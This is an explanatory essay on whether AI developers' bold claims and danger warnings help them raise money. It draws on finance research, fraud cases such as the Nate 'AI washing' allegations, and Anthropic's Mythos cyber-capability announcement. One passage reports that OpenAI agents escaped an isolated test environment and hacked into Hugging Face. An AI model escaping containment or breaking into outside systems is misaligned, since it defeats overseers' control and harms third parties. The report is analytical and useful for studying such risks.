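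In the year around the announcement, the median company's excess accruals were 0.78% of its assets, or about $1.1 million for a company of median size. Most of this came in the months after the announcement, perhaps because managers fear a lawsuit if profits collapse right after a sale. Insiders also typically agree not to sell their own shares for 90 to 180 days after an offering, which gives them a reason to keep the price up until they can sell.

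Companies that regularly disclosed a lot managed their earnings less, and their shares did better after the sale. Companies whose disclosure jumped before the sale and then fell back managed their earnings more, and their shares did especially badly. Increased disclosure went with more earnings management only when the increase was temporary. These results, from a much larger sample, broadly support Lang and Lundholm. They don't help investors much, though, because investors can't know at the time of the sale whether an increase will last.

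Press attention seems to deter only some kinds of earnings manipulation. *Accounting quality and media attention around seasoned equity offerings* finds that coverage discourages managers from changing how they run the business to flatter profits, for instance by cutting research, but not from manipulating accruals.

Price crashes are also more common after share offerings. Swedroe's *Equity Offerings & Tail Risk* summarizes a study by Boehme, Fotak and May in which 24.2% of companies that had sold new shares suffered a price crash within a year, compared with 18.1% of companies that hadn't. The link was stronger when insiders and other large shareholders were selling too. Managers may have been holding back bad news, but companies that need outside money may also just be riskier.

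### Favorable words

Counting press releases doesn't measure their tone. In *Tone Management*, Huang, Teoh and Zhang (2014) estimated how positive an earnings press release should sound given the company's performance, risk and complexity, and treated any extra positivity as an attempt to influence readers. According to Hemmings and colleagues, this extra positivity is particularly associated with share offerings and may inflate the share price for as long as six months. They also describe an experiment by Tan, Wang and Zhou in which optimistic wording made unsophisticated readers' judgments more favorable, even though the information was the same.

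A positive tone doesn't prove that managers meant to mislead. Hemmings and colleagues distinguish managers who knowingly oversell their company from those who believe their own exaggerations, and call the second case hubris. Either kind of manager can push the share price too high, and counting positive words can't distinguish between them. This is a serious problem when studying AI developers, whose boldest claims may be sincere.

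Cautious language also seems to be informative. *Seasoned equity issuers' prospectus filings* (2022) analyzed the prospectuses that companies file when they sell more shares. Companies that used more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", in the final version had to sell their shares at larger discounts, and their shares did worse on the day of the offering. If the language became more cautious between the first version and the last, the shares also did worse in the period that followed. Investors apparently took the caution as bad news but were slow to react fully. Companies may have used some of this language to protect themselves legally, since they seemed to hedge more when the risk of lawsuits was higher and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

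### First listings

Most investors have never heard of many of the companies that list for the first time. Michael Dambra, Bryce Schonberger and Charles Wasley studied about 600 first listings from 2004 to 2014 and summarized their results in *Voluntary Disclosure and Firm Visibility* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). The median company put out just two press releases in the year before its prospectus appeared. Most releases were less than a page long, and more than a third were about products.

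Companies that issued more press releases drew more investors to their official filings and tended to raise the planned price of their shares. Later, they also had more analysts following them and more media coverage. But their share prices were no less volatile, and the gap between buying and selling prices was no narrower. Both measures would be expected to fall if investors had learned more about what the companies were worth, so the press releases apparently brought attention without reducing information asymmetry much. Companies that were already attracting interest may also have had more to announce, so the publicity may not have caused all of the difference.

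OpenAI would gain little from this kind of attention because ChatGPT is already widely used. A smaller developer such as Mistral could gain more. If well-known AI developers still talk more as a listing approaches, they are probably trying to change what investors think of them rather than to get noticed.

### What carries over to AI developers

The companies in these studies were far smaller than OpenAI. The median company in Jo and Kim's study was worth $200 million and raised $43 million, while OpenAI's March 2026 round raised nearly 3,000 times that amount. Journalists and analysts also watch OpenAI far more closely than they watched a small manufacturer in 1992. That should make exaggeration easier to catch, though Robertson's findings suggest that wide coverage can also spread it.

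The reassuring results from after 2002 apply least well to private developers. OpenAI and Mistral don't have to publish the regular financial reports that may have discouraged listed companies from hype. Their shares also have no daily market price, so nobody can check whether an announcement raised the price or whether the price fell again after a sale. OpenAI's valuation was cut during its autumn 2026 round, but we can infer little about the effect of any particular claim from one negotiated change.

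Jo and Kim offer a test that doesn't need a share price: whether a company keeps talking once it has the money. A developer's capability claims look more like hyping if they surge before a funding round and fade after it closes than if they stay steady. But the test is hard to apply to a company that is nearly always raising money. Anthropic raised money in February, May and November 2026, so it had few months that were clearly before or after a sale. A steady stream of bold claims from such a company might be sincere or might be continuous hyping.

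These studies barely cover danger warnings. They measure how much a company publishes and how favorable it is, and the companies they cover rarely had reason to warn that their products might cause a catastrophe. Software that scores tone would probably count such a warning as bad news, even if investors took it as a sign that the technology was powerful. Shroff and colleagues' method for good news avoids this problem because it relies on share price movements. Researchers could now apply it to warnings from Anthropic and SpaceX, both of which have traded since 2026. They would need many warnings, preferably on days when the company announced nothing else.

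## Do private funding rounds encourage exaggeration?

A company raising money in a private round publishes no prospectus and has no daily share price that could fall if its claims turn out to be false. But it sells to only a few investors, who can ask hard questions before they pay. A private round might therefore leave a company more or less free to exaggerate than a public offering would, depending on how carefully the investors check its claims and what happens to a founder who misleads them.

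Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against lying to investors, applies to both private and listed companies. It forbids untrue statements of important facts, and misleading omissions, in connection with the purchase or sale of any security. But courts have interpreted the rule mostly in cases about listed companies, as Pollman explains in *Private Company Lies* (2020), and it is harder to use against private ones.

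When a listed company lies, its shareholders can sue as a group, because courts presume that anyone who trusted the market price also relied on the lie. A private company has no such price, so each investor has to prove that they personally relied on the false statement. A court refused to make the presumption for investors in Theranos, a blood-testing startup whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, later went to prison for fraud. Fewer than 3% of the securities class actions collected for *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2025) concerned private companies. Private companies also escape scrutiny from stock analysts and short sellers, traders who profit when a share price falls and so look for bad news.

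### What the buyers can find out

Investors in a private round get whatever information they can negotiate. The startup usually makes written statements about its condition and lists the exceptions, which forces it to reveal some of its problems. Pollman says lawyers have tended not to negotiate these documents very hard, because legal work is expensive and many startups fail anyway. One consultant who investigates startups for investors estimated that three-quarters of the 150 early-stage companies he had looked at gave investors misleading or deliberately incomplete information. The share among all startups may be lower, since investors may have hired him mainly when they were already suspicious.

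A sought-after company can refuse to answer investors' questions. Investors in one of Uber's later rounds reportedly got no financial information except a list of risk factors. Many venture capitalists turned Theranos down when Holmes wouldn't give them details of the technology. She raised more than $700 million anyway, much of it from wealthy people who asked for less information. On a stock exchange, the doubters could have sold the shares short and pushed the price down. In a private round they can only decline to invest, which leaves the most enthusiastic investors to set the price.

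The office-rental company WeWork shows how much a prospectus can add to what investors know. Private investors had valued it at $47 billion before it published its prospectus in 2019 for a stock market listing. Investors then objected to its losses and the way it was run, the suggested valuation fell to $20 billion, and the company gave up on the listing. Some shareholders said they hadn't known about the chief executive's conflicts of interest until they read the prospectus. Anthropic published a prospectus in 2026 and still found buyers for its shares, while OpenAI has not yet published one.

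Employees often know even less than investors about what their shares are worth. While the software company Palantir was still private, its offer letters let new hires take a lower salary in return for more stock options, and showed what those options would be worth if the company's value reached $50 billion, $100 billion or $200 billion. Pollman wrote in 2020 that this had obvious potential for mischief. Palantir's market value passed $200 billion in 2025, so a claim that sounds like hype can still turn out to be right.

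### Coming back for more money

Startups typically raise money every 12 to 24 months. Investors pay in stages so they can see how the company is doing before they commit more. A founder who promises a working product by spring and doesn't deliver it will have to explain why to the same investors in the autumn, which is a reason not to promise too much. But a founder who will run out of money without the next round also has a strong reason to make the latest results look good.

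In 2003 the economists Francesca Cornelli and Oved Yosha published a model of this second effect. An investor pays for the first stage of a project, sees early results, and then either pays for the next stage or closes the project. The founder wants to continue even when the prospects are poor, because most of the money at risk belongs to the investor. She is therefore tempted by "window dressing", or making short-term results look better than they are.

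Suppose an investor must decide whether to pay 30 for a company's next stage. The investor and the founder each own half of the company, which will end up worth either 200 or nothing. Good early results mean a 50% chance of success, so the investor's half is worth 50 on average and paying makes sense. Poor results mean a 10% chance, so the investor's half is worth only 10 on average and the investor should stop. The founder's half is also worth 10 if the company continues, but she gets nothing if it closes. If she disguises poor results as good ones, she gains 10 on average and the investor loses 20.

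In Cornelli and Yosha's solution, the investor holds debt that it can convert into shares. Flattering results make the investor less likely to close the project but more likely to convert, which reduces the founder's profits. With the right terms, the founder does better by not inflating the results. A fixed mixture of debt and shares gives less protection because flattering results cannot prompt a conversion.

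The threat of losing the next round may also be weaker than it looks. Venture capitalists expect to lose money on many investments and earn most of their profit from a few enormous successes. One partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz said that what matters is "the at bats per home run". An investor with this view may prefer a founder who promises too much to one who promises little. Existing investors also benefit when new ones pay a high price, so they have limited reason to correct an exaggeration they notice. Pollman adds that they may even prefer to keep a fraud quiet to avoid being associated with it.

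Pollman thinks many frauds start with sincere optimism. Founders make a generous forecast, miss it, and treat the miss as a temporary setback. They then conceal it to gain time, and eventually they lie to protect employees and customers who would suffer if the truth came out. This can go on for years in a private company, whereas a listed company has to publish figures every quarter, which may interrupt the process early.

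### How often it becomes fraud

Dyck and colleagues searched regulators' records, court files and class actions for fraud cases against venture-backed US companies founded after 2000. Excluding dismissed lawsuits, they found 550 cases among 105,342 companies, or about 0.5%. The rate was 7.2% among companies that investors had valued at $500 million or more in their first venture round. Large companies attract more scrutiny, so they may simply get caught more often.

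The researchers also looked at companies that had just gone public, since they face the same scrutiny whether or not venture capitalists backed them. Those with venture backing were 4.8 percentage points more likely to face a class action over conduct that began within two years of listing. There was no clear difference from 2002 to 2012, but there was a large one from 2013 to 2023, when founders were gaining more control over their companies and investors were competing harder to get into deals.

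Founders' age, education and experience did little to predict fraud, while control of the company mattered more. Companies where founders and investors held equal numbers of board seats were 50% less likely to commit fraud than companies where founders controlled the board. Fraud was also more common when a company had many investors, perhaps because each left the checking to the others. It was more common, too, when more of the investors came from outside traditional venture capital, such as corporations that invest in startups, as Amazon and Nvidia have in OpenAI.

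Fraud was also more common where investors held "participating preferred" shares, which let them get their money back first and then share in whatever is left. These shares resemble the fixed mixture of debt and equity that Cornelli and Yosha thought gave less protection. Dyck and colleagues explain the result differently, arguing that such terms leave founders with less to lose from failure and so more reason to gamble on an extreme success.

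Startups that first raised money when their industry was in fashion were more likely to commit fraud later. When industry valuations were one standard deviation higher at the first round, the later fraud rate was higher by 24% of the average rate. Fraud was still rare, but the finding is relevant to AI, where valuations have been extremely high.

A fraud charge doesn't seem to stop founders from starting new companies. Dyck and colleagues matched each founder charged with fraud to three similar founders who had never been involved in fraud. Over the next six years, the accused founders started as many new venture-backed companies as the others. If investors don't punish founders for alleged fraud, they seem unlikely to punish them for an overoptimistic forecast.

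Most of these cases had little to do with technology, though. Of the SEC's cases, 72% involved false statements about finances and 28% about products. Fraud also requires misrepresenting facts, such as claiming 900 million users when a company has 90 million. A company that expects to build a superhuman scientist within five years may just be wrong. Fraud data therefore cover the most extreme misconduct, but not much of the ordinary boasting that might come before a round.

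### Forecasts that stop when the money arrives

Most of what startups tell venture capitalists stays private, but some startups have published their forecasts when they went public by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC). A SPAC is a shell company that sells shares on an exchange and then looks for a private company to merge with. Its founders, called sponsors, usually get 20% of its shares, which pay off only if a merger goes through. The sponsors and the startup therefore both want investors to like the deal.

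US companies rarely publish forecasts in an ordinary first listing, partly because they could be sued if a forecast turns out wrong. Lawyers generally assumed that a legal protection for forecasts covered SPAC mergers, until the SEC removed it for them in 2024. *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) found that 80% of the companies that merged with SPACs published financial forecasts, which looked nearly four years ahead on average. The companies met only 35% of the revenue forecasts that were old enough to check, and they did worse on those that looked further ahead. On average they forecast revenue growth of 116% a year, while recently listed companies had grown by 41%.

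In the year after the merger, only 38% of the companies issued any forecast, and those forecasts extended about seven months ahead. Other recently listed companies forecast about as far ahead, so the long forecasts before the merger are the unusual ones. This pattern resembles the temporary bursts of disclosure that Jo and Kim linked to earnings management.

Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar (2023), in *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?*, studied who was persuaded by these forecasts, using investor presentations for 480 deals announced between 2010 and mid-2022. The median company that published several years of forecasts predicted revenue growth of 39% a year, and a minority with much higher figures pulled the average up to 68%. When forecast growth was faster, the share price rose more at the merger announcement, small investors bought more shares, and people discussed the companies more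 on Twitter. Institutional investors, stock analysts and the traditional press showed no clear response.

In the year after the merger, companies that had forecast faster growth had worse share returns, and investors were more likely to sue them for misleading statements. The evidence that they missed their forecasts by more was weaker, because this link faded once the researchers accounted for past revenue. Dambra and colleagues warn that companies choose whether to merge with a SPAC and what to forecast, so the forecasts may not have caused the later problems. Companies that were already weak may have made the boldest forecasts.

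Small investors can get excited about a company even without a forecast. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 listed companies that adopted internet-related names, usually ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999, during the internet boom. The companies' shares beat the market by about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, and the jump was similar whether or not the company did much business online. The shares didn't fall back in the following months, but the study only covers name changes made before the market crashed. Professional investors dominate the large private AI rounds, so neither the SPAC results nor the name changes show that bold claims would work as well there.

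### The shopping app that ran on people

According to US authorities, professional investors have been fooled by "AI washing", which means making false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. In April 2025, prosecutors and the SEC brought parallel cases against Albert Saniger, founder of the startup Nate. The details below are their allegations, and Saniger is presumed innocent.

Saniger founded Nate in 2018. Its app let people buy things from any online shop with a single tap. Once a customer chose a product, such as a pair of sneakers, the app was supposed to use AI to select the size, fill in the address and pay. During the first funding round, between spring 2019 and April 2020, Saniger told one investor that the app completed more than 90% of orders without human help, according to the SEC (2025). Contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were entering almost all the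 orders by hand.

*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, puts Nate's real automation rate at "effectively zero percent". Nate had bought some AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently. When investors checked, Saniger told them that people stepped in only for unusual orders. He restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed the automation rate and told employees to keep the figure secret. One reason he gave was that it was a trade secret.

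The explanation would have sounded reasonable, because honest AI developers also have to hide technical details from their competitors. An investor who hears "we can't show you that" often can't tell whether the company is honest. Using the product wouldn't have helped much either, because customers ordered sneakers, presumably received them, and couldn't see who had filled in the form.

In spring 2021 Saniger raised a second round with similar claims. That June he sold about $3 million of his own shares to one of the new investors, according to FX News Group's *SEC goes after Nate CEO*. In the autumn, as the holiday shopping season approached, he told engineers to build simple bots to handle some orders, although he had repeatedly said that Nate didn't use bots. He raised more than $40 million in all.

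A news report in June 2022 cast doubt on the technology. Saniger then failed to complete a third round, and Nate closed. The company dissolved in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly everything. Prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, which each carry a maximum sentence of 20 years. He lives in Spain, and as of July 2025 the SEC had not yet served him with its complaint, according to Leiva (2025).

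If the allegations are true, the need to raise more money encouraged Saniger's deception, because he had to claim a working product to get the second round. It also ended the deception, because he couldn't get a third round once outsiders knew the truth. But investors had checked the company and missed the problem, which a news report later exposed.

Public offerings don't prevent false claims about AI either. The advertising company Kubient told investors in its initial public offering that its AI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and caught far more fraud than rival products. The SEC says Kubient had no data to support this. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In January 2025, Presto Automation settled with the SEC over its claim that its voice system removed the need for people to take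 orders at fast-food drive-throughs. According to Holland & Knight (2025), the SEC alleged that people had to step in for the vast majority of orders.

These were all small companies, and the false claims were about what their products could already do. Millions of people use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and outside researchers test them, so it would be much harder for either company to claim an ability its models lack. They have more room to exaggerate about models they haven't built yet.

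### Promises without a date

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that venture capital helps sustain what the paper calls "deep hype" about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Deep hype is the promise that AGI will transform civilization at some undefined point in the future. Because nobody can check that promise now, it can keep attracting money and attention for much longer than ordinary hype, which raises expectations briefly and often ends in disappointment.

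Exaggeration is easier to sustain when the technology is general. A medicine such as insulin has one purpose, and people notice if it doesn't work. A company building AGI can change which products it expects to sell, or what it means by AGI, without giving up the promise. Venture capitalists are a natural audience for such promises because they already bet on unprofitable companies and on technologies that don't exist yet. In the paper's account, uncertainty leaves room for stories about the future, which attract investment, and that investment sustains the excitement.

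This argument fits the way staged finance works, because investors who return every year can punish a founder only for promises that have come due. If a company says its next model will double its revenue by June, investors can check in June, but if it says it will eventually automate most work, there will never be a funding round at which that claim has clearly failed. Repeated rounds might therefore lead founders to make more careful claims about the near term and to move their boldest claims into the distant future. If so, fundraising developers should differ from incumbents more in how late or vague their dates are than in how impressive their claims are.

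Belsunces Gonçalves describes the work as a theoretical paper based on statements and documents from leading figures in AGI. These can illustrate the argument, but on their own they can't show that venture capital causes exaggeration. That would require a comparison with statements from developers funded in other ways. Google DeepMind, which is funded by Google's profits, says it is building AGI, and DeepSeek said the same while its founder was paying for everything. Venture capital therefore isn't necessary for such promises, though it might still make them more common. Even DeepMind is an imperfect comparison, because it took venture money before Google bought it in 2014.

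Causation could also run the other way, because people who sincerely expect AGI have more reason to seek venture capital. The paper also describes the promises as inflated and AGI as lacking "technical feasibility", but a distant promise can be hard to check without being false. The paper's view was already contested in 2025, and AI's progress since then has made it harder to defend.

Venture capital also matters less to the largest developers than it once did. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised most of the money in OpenAI's March 2026 round. Amazon sells computing power and Nvidia sells chips, so both can profit from OpenAI's growth even if AGI never arrives. Deep hype works best when nobody has to agree on what counts as reaching a technological milestone, but Amazon and OpenAI had to do so to include one in their deal.

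## Can a warning about danger help a company raise money?

Most companies play down the harm their products could do, but some AI developers talk about it openly, and their critics suspect a commercial reason. Unlike with cigarettes, whatever makes an AI system dangerous tends to make it useful as well. For example, a model that can break into a bank's computers can also show the bank what to fix. So when a developer calls its system dangerous, investors may conclude that it is powerful. On this view, the warning advertises the system's capabilities, and journalists repeat it for free.

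Ryan Calo, a law professor who specializes in AI, wrote in Undark in 2023 that "doomsaying is great marketing." Many AI executives had just signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People who believe AI could end humanity will readily believe that its developers are doing important work. They may also worry that a business without AI will fall behind, or that China will build powerful AI first.

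Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) applies the argument to system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training, failures and safety problems. They resemble the side-effect warnings on a medicine, but companies publish them voluntarily. In its system card for GPT-4, OpenAI included an alarming story about the model but left out the prompts and human help behind it. Public figures such as Yuval Noah Harari then spread the story.

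The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the warnings are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Critics in the same article say that talk of a threat to humanity distracts from harm AI companies are already doing, such as environmental damage.

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), who works for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, mainly accuses AI executives of filling the debate with future catastrophes to distract lawmakers from discrimination and deepfakes. He contrasts this with tobacco companies, which used to answer the threat of regulation by asking for more research, and the nuclear industry, which always minimized the risk of accidents. He points out that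 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them then stopped developing them.

The distraction argument has little to do with funding. If warnings worked mainly by distracting lawmakers, Google and Meta would have good reason to issue them too, because they have at least as much to lose from regulation as Anthropic does. Only the argument that warnings work as advertising gives fundraising developers a special reason to warn, because they have to keep impressing investors.

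One of the accusers, Sam Altman, runs OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic. After Anthropic warned about one of its models in April 2026, Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing", according to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026). He had issued similar warnings himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He also signed the 2023 statement.

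### The warning about Claude Mythos

The model Altman had in mind was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, announced that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic warned that if such abilities spread to people who would misuse them, the damage to economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

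Anthropic didn't release the model to the public. It gave access to about 50 organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software first. It promised them and other participants up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

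The announcement also advertised the model, reporting that Mythos had the highest scores of any model to date on a variety of coding tests. Anthropic itself made the same point as the critics, writing that the abilities that make AI dangerous in the wrong hands make it "invaluable" for repairing software.

Most outsiders couldn't try the model, which made some of them suspicious. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an early skeptic who thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden". The suspicion was reasonable, since "it's too dangerous to show you" is as convenient an excuse as the trade secrets that Nate's founder allegedly cited. But unlike Nate, Anthropic let independent experts test the technology. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*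 that the model was "a step up over previous frontier models", with the clearest gains in simulated attacks that take many steps. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates finding a flaw from building an attack that uses it, two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together.

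Mythos was clearly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at building attacks. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some skeptics had understandably thought the two models were equally good, because some testers had used an early version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5, and both models scored near the maximum on several of the older tests.

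The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws entered in public records was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But companies that suddenly spend far more on looking for flaws will find more with any good model. In curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Epoch AI thought Mythos's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered.

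Anthropic published its own figures in its May 2026 *Project Glasswing* update. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 flaws in freely available software, all of which Mythos had rated as serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were serious. The maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

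Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities "aren't just 'hype'". The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had publicized the warning in an explainer video, was less sure. He wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he thought there was a 50% chance people had overstated the danger. The part of the warning about building attacks has held up well, but Anthropic may have exaggerated how much better Mythos was at finding flaws.

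An accurate warning can still be good advertising, perhaps better than a false one, because customers can confirm it. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all had early access to Mythos, and all three bought Anthropic shares in the private sale in November. They had seven months before the sale to learn what the technology could do, so the April warning probably mattered little to them. Anthropic also raised money in May, but it raised money so often in 2026 that the timing is weak evidence that the warning helped.

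### When a rival is listening

Competitors read these warnings too. Ding models a laboratory with verified evidence that its AI can do something dangerous. If the laboratory publishes a warning, others can take precautions, such as patching their software. But dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research.

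The model uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *q* | The chance that a laboratory with such evidence is advanced, with a lead the rival could still close |
| *u* | How likely the rival must think this is before it finds speeding up worthwhile |
| *K_H*, *K_L* | What an advanced laboratory and a less advanced one lose if the rival speeds up |
| *b* | The reward for publishing a warning |
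| *C* | The highest possible cost of publishing; the actual cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *C* |
| *x* | The chance that the rival speeds up after a warning |

The cost of publishing includes checking the evidence and removing details that would help attackers. A laboratory warns if this cost is less than the reward minus the loss it expects from the rival's reaction, so it warns with probability (*b* − *Kx*)/*C*.

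With *q* = 0.6, *u* = 0.4, *K_H* = 3, *K_L* = 1, *b* = 2.3 and *C* = 6, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often if the rival never reacted, and 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories. Speeding up is worthwhile for the rival if at least 40% do, so it would start to react. If it reacted every time, an advanced laboratory would lose 3 by warning and gain only 2.3, so it would keep quiet. Every warning would then come from a laboratory that was behind, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. The only stable outcome is for the rival to speed up some of the time.

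How often depends on a threshold for the reward:

*b*† = *K_H* + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K_H* − *K_L*)/(*q* − *u*)

In this case the threshold *b*† is 3 + 0.32/0.2, or 4.6. The reward *b* is 2.3, which is below the threshold, so the rival speeds up after a fraction *b*/*b*† = 2.3/4.6, or half, of warnings. Advanced laboratories therefore warn (2.3 − 1.5)/6 = 13% of the time and the others (2.3 − 0.5)/6 = 30% of the time. Exactly 40% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, so the rival is indifferent between speeding up and carrying on as planned.

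Now raise the reward by a fifth:

| | Reward of 2.3 | Reward of 2.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 13% | 16% |
| Other laboratories that warn | 30% | 36% |
| Warnings that come from advanced laboratories | 40% | 40% |
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 50% | 60% |
| Dangerous findings that lead to a warning and then a race | 10% | 14.4% |

With the larger reward, more laboratories publish warnings, including advanced ones that would have kept quiet. If nothing else changed, a warning would become stronger evidence of progress. The rival therefore speeds up more often, which deters just enough advanced laboratories to bring their share of the warnings back to 40%. There are then more warnings, and the rival is more likely to race after each one. Someone who studied only the published warnings would see the same mix of laboratories issuing them and could miss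 the extra racing.

Ding's model does not include investors. The reward is the benefit a laboratory gets from other people's precautions, plus any outside payment such as a government subsidy. Ding mentions publicity as another possible reward, but counting investors' money as one is an interpretation. If that interpretation is fair, a developer that can raise money by issuing warnings will issue more of them, and rivals will race more in response, even if every warning is true.

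The interpretation fits the model imperfectly. In the model, both kinds of laboratory receive the same reward, but investors would presumably prefer to fund the advanced kind. If investors could tell them apart, advanced laboratories might warn more often than the others, contrary to Ding's result.

In the model, outside rewards can also result in warnings that make an accident more likely. Without those rewards, voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely. The laboratory would suffer from an accident too, so it doesn't publish a warning if the racing would do more harm than the precautions prevent. A large enough outside reward can lead it to publish anyway. In Ding's numerical example, warnings lower the chance of an accident by 0.024 percentage points at one level of reward and raise it by 0.077 points at a higher one.

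A laboratory could avoid most of the racing by privately warning the people who need to know. When Ding adds this option to the example with the lower reward, the rival speeds up after 8% of public warnings instead of 61%. So a developer that is ahead and wants only to prevent harm has some reason to keep its warning confidential, while one that also wants to impress investors has to go public. With Mythos, Anthropic kept the details of unrepaired flaws private but publicly announced that the model could find them. But the announcement also reached governments and software companies outside the program, so going public doesn't show that Anthropic wanted publicity for its own sake.

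Anthropic's warning also differs from those in the model because the company published test scores with it, so rivals didn't have to infer its progress from the danger it described. OpenAI soon expanded its own program for giving security specialists access to its models, but Ding says public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is better evidence that developers react to each other's progress in general. OpenAI has said it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

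The model also covers only warnings backed by proof. A statement that AI may one day wipe out humanity has no comparable proof, so it is closer to the cheap talk that Farrell and Rabin describe.

### False, insincere or profitable

"It's just marketing" can mean that a warning is false, that the speaker doesn't believe it, or that it makes money. These are separate accusations, though people often treat them as one. An executive could sincerely give a true warning that also attracts investors, or give an insincere warning that turns out to be true.

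A warning that helps a company raise money can still be true. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an online supplement to a book arguing that the race to build superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, points out that a danger is equally real whether or not anyone profits from discussing it. We can use executives' motives to judge how far to trust the executives, but to find out how dangerous AI is, someone has to study AI itself, as Epoch AI did in one narrow area.

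Events have also weakened the case that the warnings are false. In 2023 Calo saw no obvious path from the language models then available to an AI that could get around every effort to contain it. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was far less serious than human extinction, but developers had warned about this kind of failure.

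The usual reply to doubts about sincerity is that the companies didn't invent the worry. According to the book's supplement, researchers with no commercial stake were warning about smarter-than-human AI years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Its writers told Altman and Musk, before the two helped found OpenAI, that the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. Altman's 2015 post also came before OpenAI had a product to sell. Calo, who knows many signers of the 2023 statement, called the message great marketing but thought most of them were genuinely concerned.

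Many people who own no shares in AI companies still hold this view, and some employees have been willing to lose money to express it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI, was prepared to give up millions of dollars' worth of its shares to speak freely. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the "world is in peril", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Sharma also made a claim that no company would choose as advertising, that the safety team faced constant pressure "to set aside what matters most".

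These replies make it hard to argue that the whole idea is a sales pitch. They are weaker evidence about any particular executive, who could use other people's sincere worry as a pitch. Altman's motives, for example, are hard to judge. According to the supplement, when he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed risks such as privacy and disinformation but left out the threat to humanity's existence that he had written about in 2015. He may have been tailoring the message to lawmakers who could regulate his company, or he may have thought they wouldn't take the larger risk seriously. His beliefs may also have changed.

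Warnings could help a company raise money even if every founder is sincere. Suppose ten people start AI companies and say exactly what they believe, with no thought of marketing, and investors happen to prefer the founders who think AI could transform or destroy the world. Those founders' companies will get the money and grow, and after a few years the largest developers will be run by people who talk about catastrophe.

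The claim that warnings attract money has the least evidence. Nobody seems to have measured what investors pay for a company before and after it warns about its technology. If warnings reliably raised share prices, every developer that needed investors would have reason to issue them, but some developers that are raising money issue few. The effect may also depend on the kind of warning. A warning like the Mythos announcement describes something the company can already do and sell, so investors can learn about the company from it. A prediction of eventual extinction applies to the whole industry, so it gives investors no reason to prefer one developer to another.

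### What do warnings cost?

Withholding a new model looks like a costly signal that a company means its warning. For weeks, Anthropic gave only about 50 organizations access to what it considered the best coding model in the world. In May it said the reason was that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

The $100 million of credits was presumably valued at the prices Anthropic charges, though, and providing the usage would have cost it less. The credits also paid for trials by some of the world's largest technology companies, which were likely to become paying customers. When a company raises $65 billion, as Anthropic did that May, a share price just 1% higher saves the existing owners about $650 million. If the announcement had raised the price by even that much, the savings would have covered the credits several times over, so an insincere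 company could have afforded them too.

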